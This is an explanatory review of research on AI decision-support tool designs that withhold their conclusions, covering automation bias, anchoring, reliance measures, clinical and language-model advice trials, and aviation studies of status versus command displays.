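# Do AI decision-support tools that withhold their conclusions improve human judgment?

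## What does it mean for a tool to withhold its conclusion?

A decision-support tool is software that helps a person make a judgment, such as a diagnosis, a hiring choice or a verdict on whether a news story is true, but leaves the decision to them. Many of these tools give a recommendation, which is the tool's own answer to the question. Some designers leave the recommendation out and show evidence, a question, a warning or a few options instead, hoping that the person will think the case through rather than copy an answer. A tool withholds its conclusion when it could state a recommendation but omits it, delays it or gives it only in some cases. A thermometer does not meet this definition because it cannot produce a diagnosis.

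### One patient, nine designs

A doctor examines a lesion on a patient's back and cannot decide between three diagnoses: melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer; basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads; and actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, sketched a diagnostic interface around such a lesion. In his sketch the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to these three. The position on the back, the colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding count in favour of basal cell carcinoma, while the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. (Miller concedes that the three would rarely be rivals in practice, since actinic keratosis looks quite different from the other two.)

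Suppose also that the tool's model ranks basal cell carcinoma first, but the lesion is a melanoma. The tool's design determines what the doctor sees.

| Design | What the doctor sees | What the tool keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Basal cell carcinoma, 80%" | Nothing |
| Recommendation with reasons | The same line, with the bleeding, scarring and colour beneath it as support | Nothing |
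| Evidence-only display | The bleeding, scarring and colour, under no heading | The diagnosis |
| Hypothesis-driven support (evaluative AI) | For each diagnosis she considers, the findings for it and the findings against it | The choice among the diagnoses |
| Short list | Actinic keratosis, basal cell carcinoma and melanoma, in alphabetical order | The ranking within the list |
| Attention signal | "No magnified image of this lesion on file" | Any view on the diagnosis |
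| Question | "What would you expect to find if this were a melanoma?" | The diagnosis |
| Human-first workflow | An empty field for her own diagnosis, then the recommendation | The diagnosis, until she has answered |
| Abstention | "No advice on this case", although the tool advised on the patient before | All advice, for this patient only |

Designers often combine these. Miller's own sketch joins a short list to hypothesis-driven support.

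Some of the designs hold back less than they appear to. A short list leaves the final choice open, but it has already ruled out four diagnoses, and the doctor may never think of them again. If an evidence-only display shows the findings that most raised the model's probability for basal cell carcinoma, it is in effect explaining that diagnosis without naming it, and a doctor who knows skin disease can work out the answer. Miller makes a related complaint that designs that hide or delay the machine's answer while still explaining it give no help with the other options. A human-first workflow only delays the recommendation, since the doctor still reads it in the end.

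### Automation bias, complacency, anchoring and framing

Automation bias is the use of a machine's output as a substitute for one's own search and checking. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) quote Mosier and colleagues' definition of the bias, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka distinguishes two types of resulting error in *Automation*, her final report on a research programme for NASA. A person makes a commission error when she follows an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite contrary information. For example, the doctor reads "basal cell carcinoma" and plans treatment for it, although the asymmetric shape and change of colour are visible. A person makes an omission error when she fails to notice a problem because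 the aid failed to detect it. Suppose the tool also marks suspicious spots on a photograph of the patient's whole back, but misses a second melanoma, and the doctor therefore does not examine it.

Withholding affects these two errors differently. Skitka observes that commission errors are possible only with an automated aid, and her definition requires a directive or warning that the person can follow. If the screen never names a diagnosis, the doctor has none to follow, so the design prevents that error. Omission errors are still possible, because a display of evidence can lack the decisive finding. Attention signals allow both errors, since a flag is itself a warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of unsafe prescriptions and found both. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software failed to give an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing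 errors than they did with no such software.

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has usually been reliable. It concerns how closely a person watches the tool over weeks or months, whereas automation bias concerns what she does with a particular output. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds the end of a shift to the conditions under which clinicians are least likely to catch a tool's mistakes. In the example, the tool has been right about the last two hundred lesions the doctor examined, the waiting room is full, and she no longer compares its output with the skin. She may be complacent for a year without harm, until the tool fails.

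Anchoring is different again, because it can affect someone who checks everything. A value or answer seen earlier pulls a later judgment towards itself. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe it as a preference for earlier knowledge when the latest evidence calls for a full revision. On her own, the doctor would have put the probability of basal cell carcinoma at 40%. She sees the tool's 80%, examines the lesion carefully, notes the change of colour, and settles on 65%. She searched and checked, but she started from the tool's number and moved too little. A human-first workflow aims to prevent this by having her commit to her 40% before she sees any other figure.

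Framing is the influence of which facts, options and questions a tool presents, and in what order and words. It can affect a doctor's judgment even when the tool recommends nothing and every statement is true. She may lean towards basal cell carcinoma if the display opens with the bleeding and scarring and puts the change of colour last, but towards melanoma if it opens with the change of colour. Similarly, the question "Does this look like basal cell carcinoma?" directs her attention to different features of the skin than "Have you ruled out melanoma?" Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach point to a form of framing in hiring software, where a highly condensed summary shifts attention to the highlighted data and may leave users less able to check the rest. Of the four biases, framing is the hardest to remove by withholding a conclusion, because almost any display involves choosing what to show.

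### How researchers measure reliance

Two fractions recur in the experiments. Both compare the person's final answer with the tool's.

Over-reliance = (cases in which the tool is wrong and the person's answer matches it) ÷ (all cases in which the tool is wrong)

Under-reliance = (cases in which the tool is right and the person's answer differs from it) ÷ (all cases in which the tool is right)

Say the doctor sees 20 lesions with a recommendation for each, and the tool is right about 16 and wrong about 4. She gives the tool's answer for 3 of the 4 lesions it got wrong, so her over-reliance is 3/4, or 75%. She departs from it on 2 of the 16 it got right, so her under-reliance is 2/16, or 12.5%. Because these percentages are calculated from different numbers of lesions, a new design that lowered her over-reliance by 25 points and raised her under-reliance by the same amount would correct at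 most one diagnosis and add four wrong ones. Readers therefore need to know how often the tool was right to judge whether a fall in over-reliance is an improvement.

Definitions of over-reliance also vary in ways that change the result. Suppose the one time the doctor departed from a wrong recommendation, she was wrong too. The tool suggested basal cell carcinoma, she chose actinic keratosis, and the truth was melanoma. She did not copy the tool, so over-reliance stays at 3/4. Le and colleagues describe the measure as making the same decision as a wrong model, but their formula counts every case in which person and model are both wrong, which would give 4/4. The two versions can differ only when there are more than two options. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) avoids the problem by counting only wrong human decisions that match the wrong prediction.

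A larger difficulty is that a person's answer can match the tool's without being influenced by it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and sets out all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. Under the traditional definition, a person who was wrong before the advice, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as over-reliant, even if the advice changed nothing. The paper also gives a stricter formula, which divides the number of correct first answers that a person changed to wrong ones because of the advice by the number of cases in which the person and the tool first disagreed. Suppose the doctor had written down a diagnosis before each recommendation and had disagreed with the tool on 5 lesions. On one of them, she correctly diagnosed melanoma and then switched to the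 tool's wrong answer. On the other two lesions where she matched a wrong recommendation, she had already made the same mistake before seeing it. The stricter measure gives 1/5, or 20%, for the same doctor who scored 75% above. It requires a recorded first answer, which many withholding designs never collect.

When a tool hides its recommendation altogether, "over-reliance" measures only agreement, because a doctor who never saw the tool's answer cannot have relied on it in the ordinary sense. Le and colleagues acknowledge that only one of their three groups saw a recommendation and that for the other two they measured agreement with the model. A doctor may agree with the model because the bleeding misled both, because she guessed and happened to match it, as a guess among three diagnoses will a third of the time, or because the displayed evidence led her to the same answer. Only the last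 is an effect of the tool, and researchers need a group with no tool to isolate it. If unaided doctors name the model's wrong diagnosis in 50% of cases and doctors with an evidence-only display do so in 55%, the display has added 5 points, even if the results table reports 55% over-reliance. Comparison with a group that saw recommendations shows how much an explicit answer raises agreement, but not how much of the remaining agreement the evidence caused.

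The Brier score avoids this trouble because it makes no reference to the tool. It compares the probabilities a person states with what turns out to be true:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability she gives to her answer in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If the doctor is 90% sure and right on one lesion, 70% sure and right on a second, and 60% sure and wrong on a third, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and her score is their mean, about 0.15. If she had been 90% sure of the wrong answer, that squared gap would have been 0.81 and her score about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 she would get by stating 50% every time. She therefore scores better if she knows when she might be mistaken, which a count of correct answers does not measure.

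### The two rival predictions

The case for withholding depends on the prediction that people will reason for themselves if they have no answer to copy. Miller proposed hypothesis-driven support on this basis. He argues that a recommendation fixes attention on one option, whereas good decision makers look for evidence against their first idea. He intends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently and leave time to explore, and he admits that people who skip a tool's explanations may skip its evidence too.

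The competing prediction is that the doctor stops copying the diagnosis but starts relying on the tool's selection of findings and options. She would carefully weigh the bleeding against the change of colour, but never ask about a family history of melanoma because the display has no line for it, and she would feel that the judgment was entirely her own. One item in the experiments by Le and colleagues is consistent with this prediction. Participants had to class houses as low, medium or high in price, and for one house the evidence pointed to medium when the correct class was high. Le and colleagues report that every participant who saw the evidence for all three classes chose medium. But this was only one house, and the study had no group without a tool, so the house may have looked medium-priced regardless of the tool.

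Several results would suggest that people using an evidence display are reasoning independently. When the model is wrong, they should give its answer no more often than unaided people do, and their Brier scores across all cases should be better. They should also bring up relevant facts that the display lacks, and their answers should stay stable when researchers reorder the facts.

If withholding the conclusion makes doctors depend on the tool's display instead, their diagnoses should change when the display changes. Researchers could test this by showing half the doctors a version that lists bleeding first and the other half a version that lists the change of colour first, then seeing whether the two groups' diagnoses differ. They could also remove melanoma from the short list of possible diagnoses and count how many doctors add it themselves. Doctors might instead ignore the display and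 perform as they would have without it, which would make them independent of the tool but mean they got no benefit from it.

Accuracy alone will often fail to distinguish these possibilities. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) imagine two forensic analysts who name the same suspect, one after reading a recommendation and the other after exploring the evidence. Benk and Miller therefore measure how much evidence people demand separately from how well they tell true matches from false ones. The two predictions can also both be true, since a doctor can reason well about six findings and still be wrong because a seventh is missing. The most informative experiments are those in which the tool omits something important that the person is able to find.

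## What does an AI recommendation do to the judgment of the person who reads it?

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment that compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer sometimes missed things that its users could find for themselves. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. For half of them, a monitoring aid announced these events and recommended the response. The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events and give faulty directives,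 but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Each participant faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one person followed none of them. Participants could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

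In Skitka's report, participants with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events, and those without it averaged 83.68. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. According to the published abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed.

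Skitka's group then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member to share the monitoring had no effect on either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each directive. Instructing people to check every directive did not significantly help either. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directives people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. These remedies solved only part of the problem, which is one reason to consider changing what the tool displays.

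### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

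| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers were about 26 percentage points less accurate than the most experienced, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct category less than half the time. The inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated the image as more suspicious than it was, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

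These figures do not show how often a radiologist would make a mistake with a real product. The experiment used no working AI, so the researchers set the error rate themselves, making 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong. Radiologists using a more accurate system would see fewer wrong suggestions but would also have less reason to check each one, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

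Dratsch and colleagues also compared cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, rather than to cases with no suggestion. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If the images were difficult and they would have rated only 30% correctly, the drop was 10 points. The study of prescribing alerts did include a comparison without the software. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than as proof.

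Other researchers have included the missing comparison with unaided judgment, mostly in different tasks. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person, and reports that wrong advice consistently made people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

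### Advice from language models

A language model can give a fluent diagnosis for almost any case a doctor types in. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Nobody had to consult the advice, but about 70% of the physicians did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

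Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages probably understate the effect of flawed advice, because three of the flawed group's six cases came with sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about twice as large.

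The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows how physicians did with flawed advice compared with good advice, but not whether flawed advice was worse than none. The researchers also planted the errors. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes would give physicians bad advice less often, but the trial gives no reason to think they would be better at catching the mistakes that remain.

Physicians do not always follow a model's recommendations. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Sánchez reports scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model scored 92% on its own. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to a model that outscored them but gained almost nothing from it, which is closer to under-reliance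 than to automation bias.

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add a System 3, which is reasoning that happens in a machine. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, including people who worked without AI, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Questions on this test have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

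PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people answered questions with or without an optional chatbot. People without the chatbot answered about 46% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot gave the right answer and fell to roughly 31% when it gave a wrong one. In the first experiment, participants used the chatbot on more than half of the trials, and those who used it followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

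The 80% figure overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot. People got more than half of these questions wrong without help, so some who matched the chatbot's wrong answer might have given it anyway. They had also chosen to open the chat, perhaps because they were already unsure. The fall from 46% to 31% is better evidence because it compares people who had faulty advice available with people who had none.

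Shaw and Nave also tested whether time pressure and incentives altered the effect of faulty advice. They report that both changed how well people did overall, but that faulty advice reduced accuracy under all of these conditions. The effect was greater among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

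### Why adding reasons does not solve the problem

If people copy an AI's wrong answers because they cannot see the reasoning behind them, a tool that explains its answers should help them catch its mistakes. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a test of this idea by researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In the study, 228 experienced evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact challenge run through MIT Solve. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers judged the evaluators' decisions against those of an expert panel.

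Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that agreement with the model was 54% among evaluators who worked without AI and roughly 75% in both groups that saw its recommendations, one with a rationale and one without. Recommendations shown alone moved evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but adding a rationale eliminated that improvement. Evaluators who saw a rationale were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including mistaken ones, and they rejected more entries that the experts would have advanced.

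The researchers argue that evaluators accepted persuasive text instead of doing their own checking, and so made fewer "productive overrides" (correct rejections of bad recommendations). A rationale helps a reader catch mistakes only if wrong answers tend to come with worse rationales. A language model can write a coherent case for rejecting a good proposal, and the text may not describe the process that produced the recommendation. An evaluator who finds no flaw in the argument has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right. However, the experiment's standard of correctness was the opinion of four experts, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

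Whether a reader can use an explanation also depends on what she already knows. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. The explanations made them follow the AI more in both cases, and often made them more confident in wrong answers.

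The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the bare diagnosis, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, a benefit that would not appear in a count of correct diagnoses but should appear in a Brier score.

Specialist knowledge may not be enough to protect physicians from a biased AI response when the case is hard. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered before seeing a model's response, after seeing it, and again after seeing its step-by-step reasoning. When the response was biased, their answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from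 about 6 to almost 5,900. The measure also combines answers that got worse with answers that didn't improve. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses as poor or neutral, so they may have sensed a problem without knowing the right diagnosis.

Explanations do not always do harm. Kokje and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations improved performance, others in which they had no effect, and still others in which they increased over-reliance.

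### Why do people follow wrong advice?

The doctor with the melanoma patient might accept the tool's wrong diagnosis because it saves her the work of looking, because it pulls her own estimate towards it, because she feels part of the responsibility now lies with the tool, or because she counts the same finding twice. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" partly because it obscures such differences. People who use the term tend to favour more training or new procedures, which do not address all these causes.

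The best evidence that people rely on the computer to save effort comes from imagined emergencies in Skitka's report. In one, 70 students pictured themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer indicates that the first engine is on fire, while the gauges indicate that the second engine is failing. The researchers told the students how reliable each source was and asked which engine to shut down. The students generally went with the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing what they saw.

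In two further scenarios, students favoured whichever source recommended doing something, which complicates this account. The preference was clearest when they imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the simulator, the aid's directives had always called for action while the gauges generally called for none, so some of the errors there may reflect a preference for acting rather than special deference to a computer. Choosing between two stated percentages is also much easier than watching gauges while steering, so the scenarios cannot show what happens when people are busy.

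Anchoring is difficult to detect when people can only press a button or not, because their answers cannot move part of the way towards the AI's. Graded answers can show such partial shifts. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching study in which people's certainty shifted towards the AI's judgment, and another in which people used the AI's judgment even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. Someone who is trying to ignore advice is not relying on it to save effort, so the second result points towards anchoring. In Kokje and colleagues' own experiments, people followed the AI less often when they saw its judgment only after giving an answer that contradicted it. Anchoring would also produce this result, but people may simply dislike changing an answer they have already given.

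The evidence on responsibility is mostly correlational. In Skitka's simulator experiment, participants who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (r = 0.44) and followed more wrong directives (r = 0.66). In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to change professional pilots' sense of responsibility by making some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected instrument readings that had not been there. If a recommendation creates such expectations, it could affect what a person believes she saw as well as how hard she looks.

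Even a doctor who checks everything and feels fully responsible can be misled by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she thinks a lesion is equally likely to be basal cell carcinoma or melanoma, and that its bleeding and scarring are three times as likely with basal cell carcinoma. These findings raise her odds of basal cell carcinoma to 3 to 1, or 75%. The tool's model starts from the same even odds, uses the same two findings and also reports 75%. If she has read the findings correctly, the report gives her no new evidence and she should stay at 75%. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, and becomes 90% sure.

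The general calculation divides the evidence into findings that both she and the tool have used, findings that only she has used and findings that only the tool has used. For each group, L is the number of times more likely those findings are with basal cell carcinoma than with melanoma. If the groups are independent of one another once the diagnosis is fixed, then:

Correct odds = starting odds × L(shared) × L(hers only) × L(tool's only)

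Double-counted odds = starting odds × L(shared)² × L(hers only) × L(tool's only)

The mistake is larger when more of the evidence overlaps. In the example the lesion is a melanoma, so moving from 75% to 90% raises her squared error from 0.56 to 0.81. It would also make her less willing to say "I don't know". However, agreement from a tool that has seen the same evidence can still be useful. If she might have misread the scarring, a second reading gives some reassurance, though less than a new finding such as a biopsy result would.

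A list of the findings the tool used could help a doctor avoid double counting, because she could see that she had already considered them. A persuasive paragraph about the same findings might feel like further support. Shaw and Nave found that chatbot access raised confidence, which could reflect double counting but could equally reflect simple trust in the chatbot. To tell the two apart, researchers could give all doctors the same recommendation, tell half of them that the tool saw only the notes they have read, and tell the other half that it also had a biopsy result. If doctors avoid double counting, the second group should change their estimates much more. None of the experiments described above varied how much of the tool's information the participants had already seen.

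### When the recommendation is right

The same readiness to follow advice that causes these errors also produces gains. Suppose a tool is right in a proportion p of cases. Let G be the improvement in accuracy from a right recommendation and H the loss from a wrong one. On average, people do better with the tool than without it when:

p × G > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (G + H)

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong answers lowered it by about 15, so access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. The same calculation for the flight simulator gives about 80%. The simulator's threshold is much higher because participants without the aid handled nearly all of the events that the aid got wrong, so bad advice could reduce their accuracy more. The scoring may overstate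 how well they did, since any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event. Both thresholds apply only if people would follow advice just as readily when its accuracy changed, and if all mistakes are equally serious. The second condition is unsuitable for medical diagnosis, where a mistake could mean missing a melanoma.

Large clinical trials measure the net effect of AI support directly, because their results include the cases in which the AI was wrong. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, and the reading workload fell by 44%.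 The trial did not measure deaths, and because it compared two ways of organising the work, it does not isolate the effect of an AI suggestion on an individual radiologist.

In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that detects possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%. But using AI routinely may make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. In another study, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. That was a single before-and-after comparison, so something other than the software may have caused the decline.

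## What did aviation research find about displays that show the situation but not the action?

If a recommendation helps people when it is right and misleads them when it is wrong, a designer could remove the recommendation and keep the information it was based on. Aviation researchers tested this idea long before language models existed. They compared status displays, which show what is happening, with command displays, which show what to do. For an aircraft with ice building up, a status display might read "ice on the tail", while a command display might read "retract the flaps".

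### The four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. Acquiring information: the system measures airspeed and temperature and highlights unusual readings.
2. Analysing it: the system combines the readings and concludes that ice has formed on the tail.
3. Choosing an action: the system recommends retracting the flaps.
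4. Carrying it out: the system retracts the flaps itself.

A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. A status display stops after the second stage and a command display continues to the third, so only the status display withholds its conclusion from someone who must choose an action.

The boundary is harder to place in medicine, where a diagnosis comes out of the second stage and a treatment out of the third. A tool that reports "basal cell carcinoma" without recommending a treatment would count as a status display by aviation's standard, but a doctor whose task is to make the diagnosis has received a recommendation. To withhold the answer from her, the tool would have to stop before its analysis reaches a diagnosis. The aviation experiments therefore bear most directly on tools that state what is going on and leave the response to the user, and are weaker evidence about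 tools that show findings for the user to interpret.

### What happened when the displays were wrong

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people identifying aircraft a status display, a recommendation, both or neither. When the information was correct, people with any aid did better than people with none. When it was wrong, recommendations hurt performance more than status information did.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 pilots in simulated approaches to landing in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Each pilot flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misidentifies the problem can make it worse.

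Accurate information from either a status or a command display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that the aid's reliability mattered too. Eighteen people matched weapons to targets in a simulated command-and-control task, with automation that either organised the information or recommended pairings. They decided faster with reliable automation than by hand. When the automation was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more if it gave recommendations than if it only organised information. When it was wrong more often, both kinds of support lowered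 accuracy. One possible explanation is that people became complacent and stopped checking the more reliable recommendations.

Status information can therefore mislead people even without a recommendation. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found the same with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. Controllers spotted conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. There was weak evidence that missed conflicts harmed performance more than false alarms did.

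### Pilots planning their way around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, watched 30 airline pilots re-route flights around bad weather. All of them had weather maps and could sketch a route on screen, and the computer then calculated its fuel use and arrival time. Ten pilots had only this sketching tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and received a suggested route automatically. Every group had computer help, so the experiment compares ways of offering or withholding a suggestion but cannot show how pilots would have done unaided.

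In one case the computer automatically suggested a good route, north of a storm, where the winds were favourable. The southern route looked clearer but had headwinds. In another case its suggestion was poor. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together.

| Planning tool | Pilots who missed the faster route when the suggestion was good | Pilots who chose the poor route when the suggestion was poor |
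|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestions | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The southern route in the first case used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Choosing the poor route in the second case was a more serious error because it was a safety risk. But the difference between 1 pilot and 4 in groups of ten could easily be due to chance, so the second case is only weak evidence that automatic suggestions led pilots into danger.

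The routes pilots chose around another storm are stronger evidence that the suggestion influenced them. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with access to suggestions took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch. Six of the sketching pilots stayed farther from the storm. All of these routes were reasonable, so the result is about how the pilots planned, not whether they made mistakes.

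Layton and colleagues attributed the difference to sketching. Pilots who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in to pick the next point. On the enlarged map they could see how close the direct path came to the storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map and thought it was fine. On this account, leaving out the suggestion helped because pilots then had to look closely at the right part of the map. A design that hid the suggestion but didn't require that close look might not have helped.

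Nine of the ten pilots who automatically received the poor suggestion still worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch. Several who accepted the suggestion had first considered a western route, rejected it because of turbulence near the end, and returned to the computer's eastern route without examining its risks as closely. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

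Pilots who sketched their own routes also made poor choices. One chose the same dangerous eastern route without any suggestion, because he picked each leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required. Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. That would save pilots much of the searching and still give them a reason to study the weather, though the researchers warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

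### Does choosing the action make failures more costly?

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much of the work the machine did and by how well people performed. It then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to +1 (same order). More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (τ = 0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the machine broke down and people had to take over (τ = −0.34, from nine experiments).

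Six experiments compared machines that only analyzed the situation with machines that also helped to choose the action. Both correlations were stronger in these experiments, at 0.68 and −0.90. The authors concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation moves from analysis to choosing the action. They suggested that people who make the choice themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps if the machine fails.

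Johnson (2025) cites the meta-analysis as evidence of "clear trade-offs", but its Kendall's tau of −0.90 gives less support to withholding than it appears to. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors worked on both. Kendall's tau measures how consistently performance falls as automation increases, not how far it falls. Small losses can produce a value near −1 as well as large ones, so the result cannot establish that failures do more harm.

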